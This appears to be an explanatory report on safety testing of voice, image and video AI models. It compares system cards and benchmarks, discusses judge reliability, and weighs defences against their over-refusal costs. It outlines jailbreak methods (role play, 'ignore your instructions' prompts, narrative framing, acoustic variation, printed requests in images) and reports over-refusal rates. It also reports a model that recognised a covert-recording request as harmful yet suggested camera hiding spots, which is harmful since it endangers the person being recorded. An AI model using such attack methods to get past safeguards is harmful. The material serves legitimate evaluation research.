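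### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives an early and detailed account of how a developer tested a voice model. OpenAI already had written safety tests. It turned the requests into speech with its own synthesiser, Voice Engine, and played them to the model. It then transcribed the spoken replies and scored the transcripts with the classifier it used for written ones. The card gives two sets of results:

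| | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Replies not unsafe, main text | 95% | 93% |
| Harmless requests not refused, main text | 81% | 82% |
| Replies not unsafe, appendix | 99% | 100% |
| Harmless requests not refused, appendix | 89% | 91% |

OpenAI concluded that refusals learned from text carried over well to speech. Both sets support this for plain requests, since no difference exceeds two points. But speech looks slightly less safe than text in the main results and slightly safer in the appendix. The card doesn't explain why the two sets differ or say how many requests each contains, so we can't tell from such small differences which form is safer.

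OpenAI listed several limits of the method. Equations, code and text that relies on layout are hard to read aloud, so OpenAI left out or rewrote tests that contained them. Either the synthesiser or the model could cause a wrong answer. Synthetic speech may also lack the intonation, background noise and overlapping voices of real use, and a transcript of the reply leaves out any odd sounds or change of voice.

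OpenAI repeated its safety tests with 27 English-speaking voices from many countries and found no overall difference in the model's behaviour. It did not measure the effect of noise in the same way, but it reports anecdotal evidence that the model became less safe with poor recordings, background noise or echoes, and when it was interrupted while speaking. The measured scores therefore leave out some conditions in which the model seemed less safe.

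The card also describes tests by more than 100 outside experts, who could try things that no written test contained. In the last of four rounds, 65 of them used the voice mode in OpenAI's iPhone app, so their speech went through the same processing as a customer's.

### What later voice tests changed

Later researchers still mostly use synthetic speech because it lets them change one feature of a voice and keep everything else the same. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026), which tests whether models that judge speech use tone of voice, gives this reason and acknowledges that its results may not hold for natural recordings.

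For VoxSafeBench, Wang and colleagues compared synthetic speech with human speech. Three adults recorded the scripts for several of the tests, and the researchers replaced only the audio. On four safety and privacy measures, the average scores with human and synthetic speech differed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and neither consistently produced higher scores. The ranking of the models hardly changed. However, the recordings did not cover children's voices, slurred speech, age or accents, so nobody knows whether synthetic versions of these are equally good substitutes.

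Synthetic speech can also affect the judge's ratings. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) replaced single turns in 100 safe conversations with synthetic readings of the same words. Judge models then rated the conversations safer by 0.014 to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect is small, and a tester can largely cancel it by synthesising the harmful and harmless requests in the same way.

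OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes newer voice models that listen and respond continuously, without waiting for the user to finish. A test that plays one complete recording and waits for one reply leaves out the interruptions and pauses that these models are designed to handle.

### Checking the file

For a picture of text, a tester can run text recognition on the processed file and compare the result with the intended words. For speech, the equivalent is to transcribe the recording and calculate the word error rate:

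(words replaced + words missing + words added) / words in the original.

Wang and colleagues discarded clips with a word error rate above 5%. That limit is very strict for short requests, because any request shorter than 20 words fails after a single error. One mistake in "How do I fold a paper crane?", which has seven words, gives a rate of 14%. But a 100-word story can contain five errors and still pass, even if one of them turns "crane" into "train". A tester should therefore also check the words that make a request forbidden.

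A transcript of the user's speech may not match what the voice model processed. According to OpenAI's developer reference, its voice models take in sound directly, while a separate speech recognition model writes the transcript. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) shows how to ask the voice model itself for a transcript without adding the request to the conversation. This transcript is closer to what the model processed, but the model produces it in a separate pass with different instructions, so it may transcribe a word correctly and still fail to take it into account when answering.

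Some content has no words to transcribe, so people have to check it by looking or listening. Three annotators reviewed 200 VoxSafeBench items and tried to identify the clue in each recording. They recognised 98.5% of the children's voices but only 91.2% of the emotional ones, and Wang and colleagues remade 23 of the 200 items. Wang and colleagues also used software to score how agitated the sample voices sounded, and rejected weak examples of strong emotions. If people can't hear that a speaker is angry, a model's failure to react to the anger doesn't show that the model is unsafe.

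### Checking what the model understood

A model may be unable to interpret even a clear file. To check this before scoring any refusals, a tester can show the model the same file in a separate conversation and ask a neutral question, such as what object is on the desk. Asking in the same conversation could draw attention to the object and change the later answer. For printed requests, the tester could ask the model to copy the words, but it might refuse to copy a forbidden question. Asking it to copy a harmless question in the same font and size avoids this problem.

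The VoxSafeBench test with a child's voice shows why this check matters. Qwen3-Omni took the child's age into account in 0.5% of its replies and Kimi-Audio in 0.3%, which makes them look equally unsafe. But when asked whether the speaker was a child or an adult, Qwen3-Omni was right 90.0% of the time and Kimi-Audio 1.3%. Kimi-Audio might improve if it got better at recognizing a child's voice, while Qwen3-Omni usually recognizes one already and needs to learn to use that information in its replies.

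Kimi-Audio scored far below the 50% that guessing would give, which suggests that it gave the same wrong answer nearly every time or did not answer the question. A model that always said "child" would have scored 100% on the same recordings, so a comprehension check needs examples of both answers. Wang and colleagues added versions with harmless backgrounds to a test of unsafe background sounds. Seven models correctly judged 46.9% of the unsafe recordings and 90.8% of the harmless ones, an average of 68.9%, compared with 50% for a model that always gives the same answer.

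Dropping every request that the model misunderstood can skew the comparison, as it can in *Omni-SafetyBench*, so testers should also report results for all requests.

### A minimal design

A small experiment can separate most of these effects. Suppose the policy forbids explaining how to fold a paper crane but allows explaining how to fold a paper boat. The tester sends the crane request in four versions and pairs each with a matching request about a boat.

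| Version | Forbidden request | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | A typed question about folding a paper crane | The same question about a paper boat |
| Text with a blank image | The typed crane question and a plain white picture | The typed boat question and the same white picture |
| Rendered image | A photograph of a paper crane and a question about folding "this" | A photograph of a paper boat and the same question |
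| Written description | A sentence describing the crane photograph and the question about "this" | A sentence describing the boat photograph and the same question |

Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Text only and text with a blank image | The effect of having any image at all |
| Text with a blank image and rendered image | The effect of showing the subject instead of naming it, including any difficulty in recognising it |
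| Rendered image and written description | The effect of seeing the subject instead of reading about it, combined with the effect of having an image |
| Text only and written description | The effect of the longer, reworded text |
| Any version and its harmless twin | How far refusal depends on the forbidden subject |

The tester can separate the two effects in the third comparison by attaching the blank image to the written description as well. The tester can keep the wording identical by printing the typed question in the picture instead of using a photograph, but this measures how the model handles printed words and provides little information about how it handles photographs. For a voice model, a recording replaces the picture and a silent clip replaces the blank image.

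#### Reading the results

Suppose the tester tries 100 crane requests in each version. With a blank image, the model refuses 90 and answers 10. With photographs, it refuses 70, misunderstands 12 and answers 18. Refusals fall by 20 points, but forbidden answers rise by only 8. If the model also misunderstands about 12 of the boat photographs, the pictures are probably hard to recognise, whatever their subject.

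The harmless twins also let the threshold calculation distinguish a model that has become more willing to answer everything from one that has become worse at telling cranes from boats. They can reveal a loss of ability unrelated to safety as well. Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, gave OpenAI's gpt-realtime 500 medical exam questions and found that its accuracy was 3.4 points lower in audio than in text.

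Every version contains the same requests, so the tester can see which outcomes changed. If 8 requests go from refused to answered and none go the other way, chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. If 8 change one way and 3 the other, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance.

The paper-crane version does not measure trained refusal, because no model has learned in training to refuse origami questions. The tester has to state the rule in the assistant's standing instructions, so the experiment measures whether the model follows a written rule, which may depend on different mechanisms. The paper-crane version is still a safe way to find faults in the files and the scoring. To measure trained refusal, the tester has to repeat all eight conditions with requests that the model really should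 refuse, and keep that material restricted.

### A benchmark with the risk only in the combination

*CSR-Bench*, released in February 2026, uses a similar comparison on a much larger scale. In its safety section, the picture and the typed question each seem harmless, and the risk appears only when they are combined, as with the photograph of a crane and the question about folding "this".

Existing test sets contain few such items. The researchers searched about 80,000 examples in one set, and only 40 remained after they required both parts to be harmless on their own. So they used language models to rewrite openly harmful questions and invent new everyday hazards, with generated pictures. Of the finished benchmark's 7,405 items, 1,087 test safety, 296 test over-refusal, and the rest cover bias and false claims about pictures.

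The rewriting introduced a selection effect because the researchers kept a rewritten item only if Qwen2.5-VL gave it an unsafe or questionable reply. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models on difficult cases, but they overstate how often models fail on typical ones. The selection also puts Qwen2.5-VL at a particular disadvantage.

A test with only risky items would have ranked Qwen3-VL-8B first among the 16 models, but adding harmless requests changes the ranking. It had the highest share of safe replies to risky items, 70.3%, but also refused the largest share of harmless requests, 36.9%. Gemini 3 Pro came second on safety, with 66.6%, and refused only 6.6% of the harmless requests.

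For 13 of the models, the researchers also tested a text-only version in which Gemini had merged each picture and question into one sentence. Adding the picture back lowered the safety scores of 12 models, and the average across all 13 fell by 6.8 points. All 13 also refused harmless requests more often with the picture, by an average of 8.1 points. A shift in the refusal threshold can't explain both changes, because a model that simply refused less would have answered more of the harmless requests.

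The models were apparently worse at telling risky requests from harmless ones when they had to use the picture. But the merged sentences also made the task easier by putting the danger or the innocent context into words. The benchmark has no blank-image version, so it can't show how much of the difference came from having an image at all.

### Sorting the replies

*CSR-Bench* also illustrates a common scoring problem. Its over-refusal judge records a refusal whenever a model responds that it is unable, unwilling or not allowed to answer, and the judge's instructions give "I cannot analyze this image" as an example. A model that can't make out an image therefore scores the same as one that refuses a request as forbidden.

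A more informative score keeps at least these outcomes apart:

- **Answered:** The model gives the forbidden folding steps, in full or in part.
- **Refused:** The model recognises the request and declines, or gives a safe alternative.
- **Misunderstood:** The model misreads the request, only describes the picture, or gives an irrelevant reply.
- **Blocked:** A filter outside the model stops the request or the answer.
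- **Failed:** The service returns an error or nothing at all, for no known reason.

The third outcome can change a ranking. In VoxSafeBench, an angry speaker asks how to use a dangerous tool, and the model should first try to calm the situation. Kimi-Audio would rank safest of the eight systems tested if only direct answers counted, because it gave them just 17.5% of the time. But it acknowledged the anger in only 1.3% of its replies, and the other 81% were broken, off topic or too general to reflect the anger.

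A test needs to count blocks separately from refusals because they come from a different safeguard. When OpenAI released GPT-4o's voice mode, it also ran a text filter on transcripts of what the user and the model said, and stopped the reply if the filter found certain content. For a customer, a block works as well as a refusal, but it doesn't show what the model would have done without the filter. A tester who counts blocks as refusals will therefore overestimate the model's own safety. Some services don't reveal which part of the system stopped a reply, so testers can report only how the whole product behaved.

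Replies that answer a harmful request can be more or less serious. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) scores each reply on how harmful it is, how closely it matches the request and how much detail it gives. The second score would be low for a reply that gives excellent instructions for the wrong task.

### Judges and repeated tries

When a language model sorts the replies, testers have to compare its verdicts with people's. Wang and colleagues had three language models and three people label 480 of the more difficult VoxSafeBench replies. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and changing the judge made little difference to the ranking of the tested models. For *CSR-Bench*, the judge matched the majority of three people on 98.5% of over-refusal verdicts and all the safety verdicts in samples of 200. However, people and the judge can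 agree while following a poor rule. If both count an unreadable picture as a refusal, the score will mix refusals with failures to read the picture.

For each form of the request, testers should separately measure how often the judge agrees with people, since its error rate may differ between forms. They should also hide which form produced each reply from both the people and the judge, because that information could bias the ratings and create a false difference between forms.

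Each version needs the same number of tries, because extra tries for one of them turn its result into a best-of-N rate. Trying several fonts or voices and reporting only the most successful has the same effect, though less obviously. Wang and colleagues mostly had the model choose its most likely words, but they repeated three tests with more random settings. Scores for the same model had a standard deviation of up to 5.4 points, so a single run can't reliably establish a gap of a few points.

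### Judging spoken answers

A transcript is usually enough to tell whether a spoken reply contains the steps for folding a crane, but it has to be accurate. Ivry and Watanabe tested this with conversations in which they had made one turn unsafe. They measured how much lower a judge scored the unsafe conversations for safety than the safe ones, at the severity level it detected least well. A text-only Llama model scored them 0.457 lower when it had perfect transcripts, but only 0.282 lower when it had transcripts from the larger version of Whisper, even though Whisper got just 1.95% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong.

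The smaller version of Whisper had an error rate of 5.27%, more than twice as high, but the judge did about equally well with its transcripts (0.288). Which words are wrong evidently matters more than the average error rate. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that a judge's verdict may depend on only a few words, so one mistake can hide the evidence. Where the service supplies the model's own text for a spoken reply, a tester can compare it with the recording instead of relying on one transcript.

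In the same study, giving judge models the recording as well improved some and made others worse. Five human listeners recognised 97.2% of the unsafe conversations on average, but they also marked 15.3% of the safe ones as unsafe.

Some rules apply to the sound itself. OpenAI scored GPT-4o's audio directly when testing whether the model copied the user's voice, because a transcript can't show this. Kim and colleagues compared spoken and written replies in 38 scripted conversations about mental health. Each ended with the user asking the model to act as a therapist or a constant companion. The model agreed in 58% of the spoken versions and 63% of the written ones, a difference of only two conversations. But its spoken replies to this last request were faster, lower-pitched and quieter than its replies at the start, and a transcript would not show that change.

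Judging whether such a change is harmful is much harder. When two people rated the warmth of 30 of the recordings, their scores agreed only weakly. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) reports better results for an automated judge that compares pairs of spoken replies and picks the one with the more suitable delivery. Its rankings correlated with human rankings at 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English, based on 416 pairs. But a judge can rank systems correctly and still misjudge many individual replies, and this one assessed speaking style, not safety. For now, a tester who wants to score how an answer sounds needs people to listen to a sample.

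## What do tests of deployed models show across releases?

Developers replace their models every few months, so test results may soon describe a model that few people use. Repeating the test on the next release can show whether safety has changed, but only if the requests, raters and scoring stay the same.

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (February 2026), Ford, Van Doren and Dix ran such a repeat test on two generations of models from four developers.

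### One set of prompts, eight releases

Twenty-six professional red teamers, who specialise in getting round a model's rules, wrote 726 prompts, half of them text only and half matching versions with a picture. The researchers sent every prompt to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus, and later to their successors: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni.

Seventeen people rated the first generation's replies and 12 rated the second's, giving 82,256 ratings in total, from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). When raters gave a 1, they also marked whether the reply was a standard refusal, such as "I can't help with that". The table shows each outcome as a share of all ratings for that model.

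| Release | Standard refusal | Any harm (2 to 5) | Moderate harm or worse (3 to 5) | Very or extremely harmful (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 19.2% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 26.6% | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4% | 19.1% | 8.2% | 4.4% |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.1% | 62.4% | 53.4% | 37.6% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.8% | 54.9% | 43.4% | 29.2% |
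| Qwen VL Plus | 31.1% | 38.6% | 30.9% | 20.5% |
| Qwen Omni | 40.0% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 18.2% |

The attack success rates in the paper's appendix roughly match the "any harm" column. This measure is loose because it includes replies that raters considered only mildly harmful, which the scale defines as having a minor, negligible impact. By this measure, the GPT and Claude models became less safe and the Pixtral and Qwen models became safer. The paper's main text gives much lower rates for GPT-4o, but they don't match the rating counts.

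GPT's share of "mildly harmful" ratings rose from 4.0% to 13.9%, while its share in the two most serious categories fell from 9.4% to 5.5%. Claude's ratings rose on all three measures of harm, although most of its increase was also in the mild category.

These comparisons are less certain because the raters changed. The refusal analysis includes 29 raters, the sum of the two groups of 17 and 12, so apparently nobody rated both generations. Raters disagreed most often over whether a reply was harmless or mildly harmful, and this is where GPT and Claude changed most. If the second group was stricter, some of the increase may not be real. But stricter raters would also have tended to raise the scores for Pixtral and Qwen, and those scores fell.

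### Did fewer refusals mean more harm?

The tests showed no consistent pattern across releases. GPT-5 gave almost no standard refusals, but its replies received far fewer ratings for serious harm than GPT-4o's. Harmless replies that were not standard refusals accounted for 17.9% of ratings for GPT-4o and 73.0% for GPT-5. Under the paper-crane policy, such a reply might discuss the history of origami without giving folding steps.

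Claude's refusals fell and its harm ratings rose. Pixtral's refusals and harm ratings both fell, while Qwen's refusals rose and its harm ratings fell. Refusal rates are also a poor way to rank different models. Qwen Omni gave standard refusals about 100 times as often as GPT-5, but it also had more than three times as many ratings in the top two harm categories.

In Ford and colleagues' counts, GPT-4o and Qwen VL Plus both refused more often than Claude Sonnet 3.5, and Qwen Omni refused more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers nevertheless describe Claude's standard refusal rates as the highest in both generations and attribute its low harm scores to frequent refusals. More than three-quarters of the ratings for each Claude model were for harmless replies that raters did not mark as standard refusals.

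Some of those replies may still have declined the request. If a model explains its concern and suggests an alternative, a rater might not count that as a stock refusal. GPT-5's rate of 0.4% therefore doesn't mean that it complied with the other 99.6%.

### What the coefficient of 2.87 means

Ford and colleagues report that text-only prompts drew more standard refusals than picture prompts did in most models, with a logistic regression coefficient of 2.87 for GPT-5. Logistic regression estimates how different factors change the odds of an outcome. If the probability of a refusal is p, the odds are p / (1 − p).

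The regression uses GPT-4o as its reference model. Its coefficient for text-only prompts is −2.03, which applies to GPT-4o. The 2.87 is a correction for GPT-5, so the two have to be added:

effect of text on GPT-5 = −2.03 + 2.87 = 0.84

These figures are logarithms. Since e^0.84 is about 2.3, GPT-5's odds of giving a standard refusal were about 2.3 times as high for a text-only prompt as for its picture version. For GPT-4o, e^−2.03 is about 0.13, so the odds were almost eight times as high for the picture version. Reading 2.87 as the whole effect on GPT-5 would wrongly imply that text multiplied the odds by almost 18.

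Even the figure of 2.3 is uncertain. Raters marked standard refusals in only 33 of GPT-5's 8,712 ratings, and because each reply received 12 ratings, all 33 could have come from just three replies. Given the paper's standard error of 0.38, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.1 to 4.9. The estimated probabilities are also tiny, about 0.1% for text and 0.04% for pictures.

The same calculation for all eight models gives these results. A ratio above 1 means that text drew more standard refusals.

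| Release | Odds of a standard refusal, text relative to picture | Any harm, text | Any harm, picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 30% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 26% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 1.0 | 12% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.34 | 20% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.46 | 63% | 61% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.22 | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 2.9 | 31% | 47% |
| Qwen Omni | 2.0 | 33% | 35% |

Three of the eight models, GPT-5 and the two Qwen models, gave more standard refusals to text prompts than to picture prompts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 showed almost no difference, and the other four refused picture prompts more often.

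Refusals and harm were more closely linked when comparing text with picture prompts than when comparing releases. GPT-4o refused text prompts much less often than picture prompts, and raters found harm in its replies to text prompts more than three times as often. Qwen VL Plus showed the reverse on both measures. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the form of the prompt made almost no difference to harm. These two models gave standard refusals so rarely that even a large change in the odds of refusal affected few replies.

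### What the pictures added

In 211 of the 363 picture prompts, the harmful request was in the typed text and the picture was harmless. In another 89, the request was printed in the picture, and the remaining 63 paired a harmful picture with harmless text. The study therefore mostly measures how models respond to a harmful typed request accompanied by a harmless picture, which is closer to the blank-image experiments than to a test of printed requests or dangerous scenes.

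The text versions were not always equivalent to the picture versions either. In one sample pair, the text names a singer whom the picture version only shows in a photograph, so a model that didn't recognise her had less information in that version. In an example from the instructions to the prompt writers, the picture version asks the model to describe a scene with a screen in it, while the text version openly asks it to defend a false medical claim. A model could reasonably treat those two requests differently.

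The kind of trick mattered more than whether the prompt included a picture. The estimated chance of a harmful reply was 32% for role play and 7% for prompts telling the model to ignore its instructions. Across all models, 35% of ratings for text-only prompts and 31% for prompts with pictures indicated some harm.

### OpenAI's image tests

OpenAI has run the same kind of image test on several generations of models. It introduced the test with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks, and OpenAI used it again for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The model receives a forbidden request that combines text and an image, and the score is the share of replies without disallowed content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives results for seven models:

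| Model | Hate | Extremism | Self-harm | Erotic content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 98.1% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.8% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.9% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9% | 97.5% | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.9% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.6% | 96.6% | 99.0% | 98.6% |

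All the scores are high, and OpenAI describes the small declines as not statistically significant. Readers can't check this because OpenAI doesn't report the number of prompts with the results. On extremism, the share of unsafe replies was 0.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 3.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna. With 200 prompts, that would be one unsafe reply against about seven, which could be chance, but with 2,000 it would be 10 against 68, which almost certainly would not be.

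The test also can't show whether images weaken refusal, because OpenAI built its separate text benchmark from difficult cases that its existing models handled badly. Lower scores on text would therefore be expected. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.5% on extremism with images and 96.2% with text, and its image scores were also higher for hate and self-harm. OpenAI's 2024 voice test of GPT-4o allowed a better comparison because it presented requests in both typed and spoken form.

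The image results cover four subjects. The text benchmark also covers gore and instructions for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, but these have no separate image scores. A model could pass by misreading the picture, and the scores don't measure how often models refuse harmless requests.

OpenAI also estimates how often a new model will break its rules in ordinary use by having the model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this method predicted about 9 violations of the harassment policy in every 100,000 replies. OpenAI left out multimodal conversations, so the estimate does not cover requests with images.

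The GPT-5.6 card has a section on vision but none on voice. OpenAI has published separate documents for some of its voice models, including the GPT-Live card, so the missing section doesn't show that OpenAI failed to test speech.

#### GPT-6 and later

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the same image test but calls the score "safe completion". OpenAI reports that Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did slightly worse on hate, where Sol had scored 99.9% in July, but OpenAI says the drop was not statistically significant.

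The card also reports large gains against jailbreaks. In one test, half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to resist one attacker's methods. OpenAI's description doesn't specify whether any of the jailbreaks used images, so the gains may not apply to visual attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, both from October 2026, also have sections on vision. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, so the models in the table above were more than one generation old by then.

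### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic sometimes releases the same model with different safeguards, which complicates comparisons between releases. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are configurations of one model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so an image test in those areas could give different results for each version.

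Anthropic lists multimodal tasks among the capability tests for Claude Opus 5, but scores on those tasks don't show whether the model refuses forbidden requests in pictures. The matched MUSE comparison does test refusal, though on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Assistants that see and hear through wearable devices

Smart glasses can send an assistant live video of what the wearer sees, along with spoken questions. In October 2026, Han, Jeon and colleagues, in *Safety for Whom?*, tested ten models in this role, including two of Google's Gemini models and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. They told each model to act as a wearable assistant, but did not use actual glasses.

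Each of the 2,902 test items pairs a real first-person video clip of 3 to 10 seconds with a harmful request in synthetic speech. People wrote 393 of the requests, and language models generated the rest, which human reviewers checked. The models received one video frame per second.

The researchers grouped the requests by who might be harmed: the user, another person in view, a specific person or group out of view, or nobody identifiable. GPT-4.1 judged the replies and counted a reply as safe if it withheld usable help, even without an explicit refusal. Its verdicts on whether replies were unsafe agreed with those of human reviewers 93.8% of the time in a sample of 225. These are the shares of unsafe replies for five of the models:

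| Model | All requests | Harm to the user | Harm to someone in view | Nobody identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 15.9% | 17.7% | 10.6% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 46.2% | 50.1% | 42.2% | 53.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 54.3% | 62.9% | 50.7% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.7% | 56.0% | 57.1% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 86.6% | 85.7% | 87.7% | 87.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live replied in speech and the others in text. Most of the models tested both ways gave unsafe replies at similar rates in speech and text, but Baichuan-Omni-1.5's share of unsafe replies rose from 66.2% in text to 72.9% in speech.

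Several models protected the user less well than other people in view, which is a concern for a device that guides the user's actions. Han and colleagues suggest that models may treat a risk to the user as a personal choice. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B did not show this gap.

Gemini 3 Flash's result looks very different from the one in MUSE, where it refused nearly all the printed requests. This difference doesn't show that video or speech caused the unsafe replies, because the two tests used different requests and the main wearable results have no typed version for comparison. Much of the harm may also be clear from the spoken words alone. When the researchers checked whether a model understood a request, they treated the speech as the main evidence and used the video to work out what the speaker was referring to.

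#### Recognising harm and still helping

In a separate step, Han and colleagues asked nine of the models what the user wanted to do, whether it could cause harm, and to whom. They counted a request as understood if the model identified the action and enough of the harm. Combining this with the original replies gives four outcomes:

| Outcome | Muse Spark 1.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
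| Understood, safe reply | 72.9% | 35.1% | 7.2% |
| Not understood, safe reply | 11.2% | 7.2% | 6.2% |
| Understood, unsafe reply | 9.9% | 35.6% | 24.0% |
| Not understood, unsafe reply | 6.0% | 22.1% | 62.6% |

Gemini 3 Flash understood 70.7% of the requests but gave unsafe replies to half of those. In one example, it recognised that a user wanted to record someone secretly and that this would violate the person's privacy, but still suggested places to hide the camera. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B failed mostly because it did not recognise the harm. Better image and audio understanding might help Qwen, but Gemini also needs to respond more safely when it does recognise harm.

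The follow-up questions may have drawn a model's attention to harm it missed while answering the user. Muse Spark's low unsafe rate may also come partly from over-refusal, which the main test can't measure because it contains only harmful requests.

Han and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave safer replies when the speaker sounded like a child. They played about a tenth of the requests in five synthetic voices and kept everything else the same. The share of unsafe replies ranged from 68.3% to 72.1%, with no statistically clear difference between any two voices. For requests that could harm the speaker, the model gave unsafe replies to each child voice 80.6% of the time, at least as often as to the adult voices.

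## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Testing a defence only on harmful requests doesn't show whether it leaves the assistant usable. A filter that blocked every message would reduce the attack success rate to zero, but it would also make the assistant useless. Hu and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained LLaVA-1.5 with textual unlearning, a safety method that uses only written examples. The trained model gave safe replies to more than 99% of the requests in two standard test sets, but it scored zero on a general test of visual skills because it had started to repeat itself.

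A defence can act on the request before it reaches the model, on the model itself, or on the answer. Any of these may make the assistant refuse harmless requests, respond more slowly or give worse answers.

### Extracted text and transcripts

The simplest input defence turns the picture or recording into words and passes them to an existing text filter. Gong and colleagues found that when a forbidden question is printed in an image, such a filter often misses it even if text recognition reads it correctly.

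A photograph of a paper crane contains no text for the filter to check. A transcript leaves out gunshots, screams and the speaker's age, and it can't show that someone is imitating a public figure's voice.

*AudioGuard* addresses this with two checks that run side by side. One classifier listens to the sound itself and scores features such as a child's voice. The other check transcribes the speech and scores the words. Suppose a policy forbids explaining how to fold a paper crane only when the speaker is a child. The rule would be:

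block if s(child's voice) ≥ τ₁ and c(paper crane) ≥ τ₂

Here s and c are the two scores, and τ₁ and τ₂ are thresholds that the operator chooses. The operator can change the policy by changing the rule, without retraining either classifier.

Across seven test sets, this system was right 87.1% of the time on average. Gemini 3 judged the same recordings correctly 74.0% of the time, and GPT-Audio 67.2%. The system took 1.4 seconds per recording, compared with 3.2 for Gemini 3 and 2.5 for GPT-Audio, but it ran on a local machine while the other two ran over the internet.

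The system's lead is largest on the researchers' own recordings. On their main speech test, it scored 83.2% and Gemini 3 scored 35.7%. They had kept only harmful recordings that a transcript filter missed, and a verdict that a request was harmful counted as correct only if it also identified the risky voice, such as an imitated one. On four existing test sets, the system beat the best rival by 1 to 6 points.

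The exact figures also need some caution, because two of them can't both be true of the same recordings. On one set, the paper reports that the system got both the sound and the words right 89.0% of the time, but that its sound classifier alone was right only 79.0% of the time.

### Guard models that take the media directly

A guard model is a separate model that labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. Older guards read only text, but several recent ones take pictures and recordings directly. *OmniGuard* (2025) accepts any mix of text, images, video and audio, and returns a verdict, a written explanation and the rule that the content breaks. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) covers the same four forms and argues that earlier guards handle text and still images well but often support video and sound only superficially.

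*SafeAtlas-VL* (August 2026) reports an average F1 score of 79.7% for its largest guard on seven multimodal tasks, 4.1 points above the best earlier guard with complete results. F1 combines the share of harmful items that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The guard did slightly better on requests (80.6%) than on answers (77.7%). It also scored 83.7% on text alone, a little above the best guard made for text, although its training data contained no text-only examples. Transferring safety training from picture-and-text pairs to text may be easier than the reverse, because each pair already includes text.

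An F1 score near 80% can mean a lot of over-refusal. Suppose a guard catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. Its F1 score is 80% on a test with equal numbers of each. But if only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the guard catches 80 harmful requests and blocks 19,980 harmless ones out of every 100,000 requests. An operator would have to set the guard to flag far fewer requests, and it would then miss more harmful ones.

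### A guard and a warning compared on speech

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues tested two defences, VoiceShield and a defensive instruction, on the ten open audio-language models from their attack study. VoiceShield, a guard based on the speech recognition system Whisper, checks each recording before the model receives it. The defensive instruction is a warning in the model's system prompt. The table shows attack success rates, with the over-refusal rate in the last row.

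| | No defence | Guard | Defensive instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct speech | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Written jailbreak read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Narrative framing | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Content dilution | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Varied acoustic delivery, 20 tries | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Signal changes, 20 tries | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Average | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

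The guard stopped nearly all the written jailbreaks read aloud. It stopped a smaller share of plain harmful requests, perhaps because it had learned to recognise typical jailbreak wording. It did almost nothing against attacks that vary the acoustic delivery, which succeed if any one of 20 recordings, most of them not in English, gets through.

The instruction worked against every attack in the test, but models given it refused almost half of the harmless requests. The test used 200 requests, half of them harmless. The number that all ten models answered fell from 23 with no defence to 14 with the guard and 2 with the instruction.

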